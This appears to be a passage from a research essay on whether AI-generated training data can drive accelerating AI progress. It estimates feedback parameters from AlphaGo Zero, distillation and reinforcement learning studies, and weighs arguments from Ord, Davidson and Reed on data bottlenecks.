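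Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt", and give an example in which AI improves only part of a system. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed for a task. Reducing the compute for one of them by a factor of ten cuts the total by 45%, and reducing it by a factor of a hundred cuts the total by only 49.5%. Generated data could likewise produce only a growth spurt if it improved maths and programming but the next stage of AI research depended on something else.

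Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) modelled a spurt that comes from self-generated data itself in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They studied a language model that writes several answers, picks the best by its own judgement and trains on it. They assumed that the model improves because its selected answers are better than its typical ones. Training raises the quality of both, but the typical answers improve faster, so the gap closes and progress stops.

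In their equations, the remaining gap shrinks by a fixed percentage each round. If the quality of the selected answers didn't change, the typical answers would improve by the size of the gap that training can close. If the selected answers improved half as fast as the typical ones, the total gain would be twice that gap. In their experiments, several models closely followed the predicted curve. Adding a limited amount of outside data could raise the final level, and the timing of the addition made little difference.

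These results come from fine-tuning one model with its own judgement as the verifier, so they don't give a limit for a developer with reliable outside tests. But they show why a modeller shouldn't assume that values of b and ε measured over the first few rounds stay constant over many orders of magnitude.

### What a fixed budget changes

Suppose the developer remakes its data for every model, ε = 0, and the total compute for training and generation, C + G, is fixed. Effective compute is then proportional to C × G^b, so it is highest when generation gets a share b/(1 + b) of the total, which is 29% if b = 0.4.

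Shifting another five percentage points of the total from training to generation would lower effective compute by 0.8%, and shifting ten points would lower it by 3%. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the loss, so small shifts have almost no effect. Economists call such an effect second order. At the best split, the last chip in each use contributes equally, so a small shift loses the developer about as much in training as it gains in data.

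The same reasoning applies to chips that the developer takes from experiments. If a developer already divides its compute well, moving a few more chips into generating data would add little to forecast progress. But a developer with only 5% of its compute in generation could raise effective compute by 25% by increasing that share to 10%.

None of this weakens the loop from ε, which works without any change in the split. In this simple case the best split doesn't change, because it depends only on b. If data lasts, the best split is harder to calculate, because traces generated today also help to train later models. The best share then depends on how much the developer values those later models compared with the next one.

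Developers may still be working out the best split of chips, because generating data on this scale is fairly new. Each shift towards that split gives a real but temporary boost. A modeller who looked only at this period could easily mistake the boost for a feedback loop.

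## What is the case for a separate loop, and can it continue past human-quality data?

In the data-stock equations, generated data creates a loop only if it improves the next model (b above zero) and the better model then produces more useful data per chip (ε above zero). Toby Ord gave a reason to expect both in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A reasoning model gives better answers when it thinks for longer. If a developer trains a new model to give those answers quickly, the new model can improve on them by thinking for longer. The developer can repeat this cycle without new research ideas.

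### The example of AlphaGo Zero

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It used expert iteration, as the Hex experiments did. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, and a search ran the network thousands of times to choose each move. The network then learned to predict the search's moves.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero was winning 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days, with a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

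So the search was still adding more than 2,000 points when progress stopped. It still found far better moves than the network would have chosen, but the network could no longer learn to predict them. In the equations, b had fallen to roughly zero, and more games would probably not have helped. A larger network might have learned more, but it would have needed more compute for every move.

For language models, Ord suggests starting with a model such as GPT-4o, letting it reason at length, and training a successor to reach the same answers without writing out the reasoning. He says this could fail if the process levels off quickly, needs a larger model at each step, or takes too many steps.

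The number of rounds needed could be a serious problem. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay, Ord (2025) calculates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds, one every 50 minutes. At one round a week, that many would take 22 years. A language model might need far fewer, because it starts with a great deal of knowledge, while AlphaGo Zero started with random play.

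Ord is also more cautious in the revision. In the first version he raised the possibility of "explosive growth in capabilities", but in the second he writes of more rapid growth. He adds that nobody has yet seen AI companies use the method successfully for language models, and that it may work in mathematics and coding but not elsewhere.

### Amplification without an answer key

The cycle is called iterated distillation and amplification, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was among those who developed it independently. Amplification means using more compute to get better work out of a model, and distillation means training a new model on that work. Expert iteration has the same two steps.

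Christiano instead wanted people to be able to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building up the training signal from easier problems. In OpenAI's description, people break a slightly harder task into pieces that the current model can already solve. The combined solution becomes training data for the next model, which can then help with even harder tasks. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) suggests that researchers could test such methods within AlphaGo Zero's own design.

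Expert iteration strengthens a training signal that already exists, such as the result of a game. Christiano's version is meant to create a signal where there is none, so in principle it could extend the loop to work that tests and proof checkers can't grade. But errors can add up when a task is split into pieces. If there are 20 pieces, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, the whole solution is correct only 36% of the time.

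### Are the conditions in place?

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers could run such a loop on language models. Model size relative to what the Chinchilla rule recommends has been falling by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. Overtraining has increased over the same period. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, has fallen by a median of about 73-fold a year, but this figure is very uncertain. Another way of averaging the data gives 32,000-fold, mainly because of one outlier, and leaving out that outlier gives 27-fold.

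Both trends make reasoning traces cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, but acknowledges that the loop is "not directly observable" in the data. Developers would want small, cheap models even without the loop, because customers use them so heavily.

The 73-fold fall isn't an estimate of ε either. It is a fall in cost, calculated as the number of tokens a model writes times the price the developer charges, so it includes cheaper chips and changes in profit margins. It is also the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score. A developer that wants to improve its best model needs traces from harder problems each year, and their cost may have fallen much more slowly.

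Models probably can't keep shrinking at this rate. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the smallest workable size is about 30% of the recommended one. A model that began at the recommended size and shrank by a factor of 0.58 a year would reach that limit in a little over two years. Another study trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter without apparent harm, so the limit may be much lower. But a third found that models below a certain size can't learn rare, complex tasks however much data they see, because common tasks use up their capacity. A developer would most want to use generated data to teach those rare, complex tasks.

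### Running out of human examples

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, language models have learned most of what they know from people. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson examines what happens when human data runs out.

Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data a developer can easily get from experts or their work. Past improvements have moved training data towards this ceiling. For example, developers filter out bad text, and OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. The company Mechanize turns existing software into training environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

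Above the ceiling, developers have no human examples to copy and must construct the data. A model could think for a long time to produce a better demonstration than any it has seen. This is the amplification step in Ord's loop. Davidson expects this to work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves, and a successful attempt at such a task is better than any human example. But constructing data is harder than collecting it, so he expects progress to slow when AI reaches the ceiling.

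Davidson doesn't expect a data bottleneck to stop progress from accelerating. In an example from the Forethought newsletter, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A data bottleneck might make both stages 50% longer, at six months and a month and a half, but the second would still be four times as fast as the first. AI has no human examples to learn from in either stage, so the lack of them doesn't make the second stage harder relative to the first. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

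He is less worried about the quantity of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. A fixed number of chips also limits how much text a developer can train on. Most of the growth in D in the data-stock equations would therefore have to come from better data, so the difficulty of constructing it matters even more.

The slowdown could also be smaller than Davidson expects. In many fields, training data has been approaching the ceiling for years, and if software progress hasn't slowed there, the effect is probably modest. He also describes a case in which crossing the ceiling helps. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches human quality, that difficulty has already slowed past progress. It disappears once AI is above the ceiling, so r would be higher than past trends suggest. Davidson thinks a sudden change is more likely,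 though, because collecting data and constructing it are different kinds of work.

### The paradigm tax

A second problem is that AI systems may make discoveries that no human has written about. Today's models understand the transformer because they learned from a vast number of tutorials, forum answers and programs written by people. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax.

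A person could learn a new technique from a few papers, but current models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a human processes in a lifetime. Models might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind on new methods that AI had invented. To prevent this, a developer could have AI write a large amount of varied training material about the new technique.

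Writing that much text would take little compute. A model with 10^11 active parameters could write 100 billion tokens with 2 × 10^22 operations, or 1/5,000 of a 10^26-operation training run. Making the text worth learning from would be harder. Human tutorials and code reflect years of experience with what works, and AIs doing research would have to gain similar experience by running experiments.

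Davidson argues that the tax, like the loss of expert examples, slows each stage without stopping acceleration, since every new paradigm starts with nothing written about it. Better learning methods would eventually remove the tax, because models that can learn a technique from a short description don't need the extra text.

### A constant handicap or a growing one?

Davidson's argument depends on the handicap staying about the same as AI improves. In his example, if the second stage took six months instead of one, it would be as long as the first and progress would no longer accelerate.

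In the data-stock equations, a constant handicap lowers η, the rate at which chip time becomes useful data. This doesn't change the threshold, r + bε > 1, because η doesn't appear in it. A handicap that grows with capability lowers ε, so it can affect whether the condition is met.

In the earlier case, r = 0.7, b = 0.4, ε = 1 and μ = 1, so r + bε is 1.1. Once growth has settled into its long-run pattern, halving η makes every doubling of effective compute take 2^(bβ/(1+bβ)), or about 1.29, times as long. The table compares this with a growing handicap that cuts ε to 0.5.

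| Case | r + bε | Days for doublings 1 to 5 | Days to a 32-fold gain | Days to the next 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 1.1 | 30, 29, 27, 25, 24 | about 135 | about 100 |
| Constant handicap (η halved) | 1.1 | 39, 37, 34, 32, 30 | about 175 | about 125 |
| Growing handicap (ε = 0.5) | 0.9 | 30, 32, 34, 37, 39 | about 175 | about 235 |

Both handicaps delay the first 32-fold gain by the same amount, so an observer couldn't tell from the total delay which one was at work. But they could tell from whether successive doublings get shorter, as they do under a constant handicap, or longer, as they do under a growing one. By the second 32-fold gain, the growing handicap has nearly doubled the time needed.

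Even a large constant handicap has a limited effect in this model, because research also contributes to progress. The yield of useful data would have to fall by a factor of three to make every doubling 50% longer, as in Davidson's example, or by a factor of 16 at μ = 0.3.

A handicap that grows is a greater threat to acceleration. In this case, acceleration ends when ε falls below 0.75, so for it to continue, each doubling of effective compute must make the same chips at least 1.7 times as productive at generating useful data. Forethought's median case, which counts data as part of software, has an even smaller margin. If β rises from 0.25 to 0.30, r falls from 1.2 to 1. Each doubling of software efficiency would then slow further progress by 19% instead of 16%.

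Davidson shows that losing human examples is a handicap of roughly constant size, but he doesn't show that good data gets no harder to construct as AI moves further above the ceiling. A more difficult problem might need longer traces, more failed attempts and a more demanding check. Past estimates of β can't settle this, because they come from when developers could still collect better data from people.

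AI will also probably pass the ceiling set by human examples at different times in different skills. If it does so first in mathematics, then in programming and later in choosing experiments, the average yield of useful data will keep falling throughout that period. This series of one-off slowdowns would look like a low ε until AI had passed the ceiling in the last important skill.

### Skills that nobody has written down

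Davidson's critics doubt that developers can get enough of the right data even to reach this stage. Davidson accepts that a data shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but he expects fewer problems afterwards, because AI companies can watch their systems do research, see where they fail and build training tasks to fix the weaknesses.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the shortage would slow an intelligence explosion too. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he points to skills such as judging which research is promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. People learn these skills through experience and record little of what they know. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed expects it would take months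 to gather the first data and longer to learn how to use it. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that more efficient learning can't make up for relevant data that doesn't exist. Reed asks how far AI coding would have come without the internet, and says that most other work is in that position. For example, the internet has plenty of advice about negotiation but few step-by-step records of people negotiating. Simulations don't help if AI can't tell whether success in the simulation carries over to the real task.

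That essay is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field. Reed treats coding as an exception, partly because a company such as Anthropic uses its own coding tools and can see how well they work. So his argument is stronger against a loop that improves every skill than against one that only has to improve AI research. The narrower loop would still have trouble with the research skills he lists, because success at them can take months to become clear.

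Peter McIntyre objects that skilled labour is limited. He runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI companies, including environments that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Designing those takes experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are only so many good ones to hire. He warns that companies that try to go faster will "just produce slop".

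According to Reed, a Mechanize engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single observed weakness. At that rate, a thousand engineers would build about 50,000 environments a year, however many chips were available to run them. More chips would let a model practise longer in each environment, but it learns little from tasks it already solves every time. If people have to design each new task, a better model doesn't get more useful data from the same chips, and ε is close to zero.

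AI companies seem willing to pay for more data. Transformer reports that they spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and that some people guess data generation uses about 20% of their compute. Davidson expects the market to find a way to supply the data. Companies can pay more experts to build environments, but the loop would gain much more if AI could design good environments itself.

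The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different concern. He expects developers to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field and skill they want a model to master. In the equations, b for overall capability could therefore be small even if each dataset works well for its own skill. For example, a million mathematical traces might greatly improve a model's mathematics but do little for its judgement about which experiments to run.

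Davidson replies that a trained network's skills may transfer poorly even when its training method transfers well. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. If AI researchers find a method that learns from as few examples as people do, they won't need huge datasets for every job. This is a reasonable answer about the period after such a discovery, but the discovery would be a research advance. The answer doesn't show that a developer could make that discovery by running its existing recipe for generating data.

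### Proofs that people had not found

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI can produce material beyond the human record. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

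Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of them had come with Lean code.

These proofs are above Davidson's ceiling, since no person had written them or knew how to. They also required surprisingly little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens.

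At that length, the traces behind all 372 results would total between 0.4 and 7 billion tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in DeepSeek's dataset for R1. The success rate was about 9%, so if failed attempts were equally long, generating all the attempts would take about 3.6 times as much compute as training once on the successful traces. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention using the proofs for training. The proofs show that a developer can make data of this quality, but not that anyone has trained a new model on it.

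People also still provided the problems. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but somebody has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. A model could use any amount of compute on it without finding a proof. Another mistake could make a theorem trivial, and a training system would then reward the model for proving almost nothing.

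In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. This matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to know whether the conjecture is true, but less for training, because a correct proof of a difficult corollary is still a good example of reasoning.

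Few other fields have such a reliable check. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on the SWE-bench benchmark. A developer that trained on everything the graders passed would also teach its model to write code that maintainers don't want.

For AI research, the check is often an experiment. Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters uses 2 × 10^18 operations to write 10 million tokens while designing a better training method. If testing the method requires a small training run of 10^20 operations, the test takes 50 times as much compute as the design. A better model could propose good methods more often and so need fewer tests for each success. But the developer would still need experiment compute to find out which traces to keep, so a shortage of it would slow this part of the data loop as well as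 the research itself.

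## Does a more capable model make better training data per unit of compute?

Many experiments bear on how much generated data improves the next model (b) or how much more useful data a better model produces (ε). Researchers usually ran them to find a cheaper way to train a model. But most compare equal numbers of traces, whereas ε depends on what models produce with equal compute.

The answer also depends on why one model is more capable than another. A larger model usually solves more problems per attempt, but each token takes more operations, so the same chips can run fewer attempts. In a software intelligence explosion, models improve through better methods and data, so they can stay the same size and need no more compute per token. An experiment that compares a large model with a small one can therefore give a negative ε even if ε is positive for software improvements.

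### A larger model or more attempts?

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The larger model uses about three times as many operations per token, so the researchers let the smaller one make three attempts at each problem for every attempt by the larger one. They kept the solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned both Gemma 2 models and a separate student model with 7 billion parameters on each dataset.

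On MATH, a set of competition problems, all three models did better when trained on the smaller model's data, with relative gains of 2% to 6%. Even the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the smaller model's solutions than with its own. The smaller model had solved more of the problems and found about twice as many distinct correct solutions to each, though more of its solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

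The results were similar when Bansal and colleagues spent equal amounts of money on solutions from two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. One solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash, and models trained on Flash's data did 11% to 32% better than those trained on Pro's. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, since they include the company's profit margin.

These results seem to imply a negative ε, but students learned more from the larger Gemma model when each model made only one attempt per problem. The larger model's attempts were better, but not by enough to make up for each one taking three times as much compute.

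The counts of distinct correct solutions allow a rough estimate of ε. With 30 attempts per problem, the smaller model found 2.25 times as many as the larger model found with 10, so the larger model found 3/2.25, or 1.33, times as many per attempt. When the smaller model had three attempts and the larger model had one, the larger model found 1.6 times as many per attempt.

The larger model had three times the training compute of the smaller one if both trained on the same amount of text, and nine times if the text grew in proportion to model size. Over that range, the per-attempt advantage implies an ε of 0.1 to 0.4 for a model that improves without growing. If we count the larger model's extra operations, ε is −0.7 to −0.3.

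Measuring ε on a fixed set of problems probably understates it, because a developer would give a better model harder problems. If the better model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts and the weaker model once in a thousand, the better model produces ten times as many usable traces from the same number of attempts. The gain is much smaller on problems that both models already solve reliably.

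### Better models of the same size

More recent reinforcement learning experiments come closer to measuring the effect of better software. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn to play. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of chess moves, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions.

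A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the share of puzzles solved by more in models that had seen more games in pretraining. Across runs, the correlation between this gain and the number of games seen was 0.84, while model size mattered less. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

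The versions of the language model are all the same size, so generating a token takes the same compute in each. The later versions still gained more from the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, which is good evidence that ε is positive but doesn't establish its value. They may have produced better traces or learned more from each one, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. The gain also rose by a roughly fixed amount with each doubling of pretraining data, so each doubling raises the gain by a smaller percentage as models improve.

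In a larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If Scout had ten times the effective compute, this sixfold saving would imply an ε of about 0.8. That is probably too high, because some of the saving may come from a lead Scout gained in pretraining rather than from better data.

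A larger model doesn't always do better at equal compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model initially beat the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute because it could complete more training steps.

### When a better teacher stops helping

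A better teacher can make a student worse, even when improving the teacher takes no extra compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token of ordinary text, so the training involved no reasoning or filtering.

Busbridge and colleagues found that better teachers produced better students up to a point, then worse ones. They call this the capacity gap, where the student can no longer imitate the teacher. Stronger students could benefit from better teachers before this happened. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected how well the teacher predicted text, so a small, well-trained teacher was as useful as a larger one with the same prediction error.

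They also counted the teacher's compute in several ways. When they included both training the teacher and running it, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, and training it on more text worked better than making it any larger. If the teacher had no other use, distillation always did worse than using all the compute to train the student directly. Distillation saved compute only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a limit that rose with the student's size.

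*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found a similar mismatch with reasoning traces. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 often did little for a 3-billion-parameter student, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be a poor match for a 14-billion-parameter student.

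*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a test of whether a trace suits a student model. The researcher gives the student part of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish it. A student that can't continue from the middle of a solution may learn little from training on all of it.

The mismatch between teacher and student should be smaller in a data loop, where they are successive versions of one model. It could return if the teacher uses a lot of search or extended thinking, as happened with AlphaGo Zero.

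A better teacher doesn't have to use more compute. In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained the same student models on solutions from two teachers, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the older Qwen2.5-72B. With 32 correct solutions per maths question, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 42.4% when trained on DeepSeek's solutions and 33.8% when trained on Qwen's.

The comparison matched the number of solutions instead of the compute. But DeepSeek-V3.1, the better teacher, uses 37 billion active parameters per token, about half as many as Qwen. It therefore also used less compute, unless its solutions were more than twice as long or it failed much more often. A positive ε describes this kind of improvement.

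### How quickly do the gains flatten?

Guo and colleagues also measured the effect of generating more solutions to the same questions. They used 1,833 maths questions and 2,010 physics questions, and varied the number of correct solutions to each from 1 to 32. The maths score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained on DeepSeek's solutions rose from 29.3% to 38.6%, or about 1.9 percentage points per doubling of solutions. The weaker teacher's students improved more slowly, and some had stopped improving by 16 solutions per question.

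Their explanation is that each solution exposes the student to some of the teacher's useful techniques. In a set of 32 solutions, a technique that appears in one solution out of ten has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, while one that appears in one out of a thousand has only a 3% chance. The common techniques soon repeat, and further gains depend on increasingly rare ones.

This account predicts a ceiling for any fixed set of questions and teacher, but the evidence for a ceiling is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. A curve with a ceiling, fitted to results for up to 16 solutions, predicted the results for 32 with an average error of 0.45 percentage points. A line with the same gain for every doubling did almost as well, with an average error of 0.54 points.

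New questions helped more than extra solutions once the datasets were large. But questions that DeepSeek wrote based on the existing ones did worse than the same number of extra solutions to the original questions. A loop that relies on model-written questions may therefore have a lower b than one with a steady supply of new questions from outside. Guo and colleagues tried only one method of writing questions, and a stronger model might write better ones.

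Reinforcement learning flattens too. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including one run of 100,000, and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the eventual gain = 1 / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^n)

The midpoint is the compute that achieves half the eventual gain, and n controls how steep the curve is. Their recipe had an n of about 2 in one set of tests, so doubling the compute from the midpoint raises the share of the gain achieved from 50% to 80%. A second doubling raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well.

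The ceiling applies to a given model, method and set of problems. Using higher numerical precision in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Longer reasoning traces, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. So once performance levels off, a developer needs a better method or a better starting model to improve it further.

It is still unclear how widely the S-shape holds. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. How well the curves predicted later performance depended on the training data and the kind of task.

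### An estimate of b

A test score alone doesn't give b, which measures gains in effective compute, but we can estimate b from the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When a developer remakes its data for each model, the data-stock equations imply that the best share of compute for generation is b/(1 + b). The best split is the same for any score that rises with effective compute, so puzzle scores can be used without conversion.

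Shen and colleagues estimated this split for chess. The best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If we treat reinforcement learning compute as G, those shares imply a b of 0.25 to 0.39.

Ord's comparison for OpenAI's o1 implies nearly the same value of b. He estimated that ten times more reinforcement learning compute had about the same effect as doubling pretraining compute, which makes b equal to log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. The agreement may be partly luck, since one estimate comes from small chess models and the other from a few points on a company's chart.

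Both estimates are also for skills that the developer was training directly. A developer that wants a generally more capable model needs gains in those skills to carry over to others, and they often don't. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. So b for overall capability is probably below 0.3.

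### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another once in 500 attempts. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate has risen from 25% to 45%, which makes it more useful to customers. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the old model would probably have solved both, while the new one would produce no successful traces for the harder problem.

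In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models and tasks in maths, programming and vision. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt or a few, but the originals solved more problems when given many. The trained models' reasoning stayed within what the originals could already produce, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher added new reasoning patterns.

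In a data loop, reinforcement learning would therefore raise the yield on fairly easy problems and lower it on the hardest ones, which are the most useful for the next round. Distillation can't easily make up for that loss at the frontier, where the only stronger teacher is the model itself run with more inference compute.

Later studies have found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues mostly saw the same decline in maths when they allowed 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on maths raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

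They also compared the strategies that Qwen used before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that these strategies were new, since the original model might have used them in a larger sample.

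Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability a model gave to every legal chess move, so they could see which moves reinforcement learning strengthened. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability to one of the model's top three choices. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles, which helps explain why the models gained little when they had 16 attempts.

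AI agents that use tools may benefit more from reinforcement learning. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that a trained agent's lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. The trained agent was better at combining the information it retrieved. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on the starting model, and that training makes the model more reliable at tasks it can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

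That would suit a developer that keeps choosing problems the current model can barely solve, but one that trains repeatedly on the same problems is more likely to see the decline.

### Training on a model's own outputs

Models can get worse when they learn from text that earlier models wrote, a problem known as model collapse. Rare patterns disappear first. If a pattern occurs in one in a thousand documents, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the pattern, in which case models trained only on its output can't learn it either.

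Whether the developer keeps the earlier data makes a large difference. Suppose a simple model estimates an average from 1,000 real measurements, generates 1,000 artificial ones around that estimate, uses them to make a new estimate, and repeats the process. If each batch replaces the last, the sampling errors add up, and the tenth estimate has ten times the expected squared error of the first.

If the model keeps every batch, the second estimate moves by only half of the new sampling error, the third by a third, and so on. The expected squared error is then multiplied by

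1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. The example is far simpler than a language model, but its result agrees with what the survey *Beyond the Black Box* found about replacing and keeping the original data.

Keeping the old data prevents the decline but doesn't improve the model. To improve it, the developer needs a verifier that supplies new information. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a reliable verifier prevented collapse, then tests what happens when the model has to verify its own outputs.

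In one experiment, Qwen 1.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters answered school maths questions, judged their own answers and trained on the ones they accepted. Within two or three rounds, the accepted answers were hardly better than the average answer, so the models had nothing more to learn from them. Models of every size reached this point about equally quickly. After training, the models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each but fewer when given many, as also happens with reinforcement learning.

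Sun and colleagues later described a similar limit in their equations for self-improvement. A larger model may gain more from the first round of a self-improvement loop, but it doesn't keep improving for longer. Expert iteration with an outside check can continue much further, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, where the rules of Go determined the winner of every game.

### Tasks without a reliable check

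The estimates of ε and b above come from tasks whose answers a program can check. Without such a check, ε also depends on how well the model can judge its own work. Song and colleagues measured this for Qwen, Llama and Yi models. Each model wrote and scored 128 answers to every maths question, and the researchers calculated how much more accurate the high-scoring answers were.

The smallest models gained almost nothing from choosing among their own answers. For larger ones, Song and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy by the gap between the original accuracy and 100%, so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as a quarter. With the best scoring methods, this fraction rose steadily with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Better models therefore get more out of their own answers, but a constant ε would eventually require the fraction to exceed one, which is impossible.

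Every model wrote the same number of answers, so the larger models used more compute. When Song and colleagues had one model write the answers and another judge them, selection was more useful with a better judge but less useful with a better writer, because the better writer's mistakes were harder to spot. In a data loop, the writer and the judge improve together, so the two effects work against each other.

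On some tasks, choosing among answers added little or nothing at any model size. On a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 41% for one with 72 billion. Choosing among answers added less than one percentage point at every size, because a model that can't answer a factual question usually can't identify the correct answer either.

Four-by-four sudoku puzzles are easy to check, but among the Qwen 2 models only the largest could check them well enough to help. Selection raised that model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. A short program could have checked every model's answers perfectly, which would have let the smaller models start learning from their few correct solutions much earlier.

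Bansal and colleagues repeated their comparison without an answer key. More than 65% of the Gemma solutions to the MATH problems were wrong, and filtering them with a language model judge cut this to about 25%. The larger Gemma model's data was now slightly better at equal compute, reversing the earlier result. Extra attempts are less useful when the verifier accepts many wrong solutions.

Without a filter, more data could do harm. Two of the three students learned more from five Gemini Flash solutions per problem than from 35, because the larger set included more wrong answers, and b was negative in that case.

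There is less evidence on tasks with no single right answer. In the same study, cheap responses from Flash worked better than a smaller number from Pro for teaching models to follow instructions. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) found that the effect of using a larger model to write the data varied widely between tasks, which included classifying news and summarising papers.

### What values of bε are possible?

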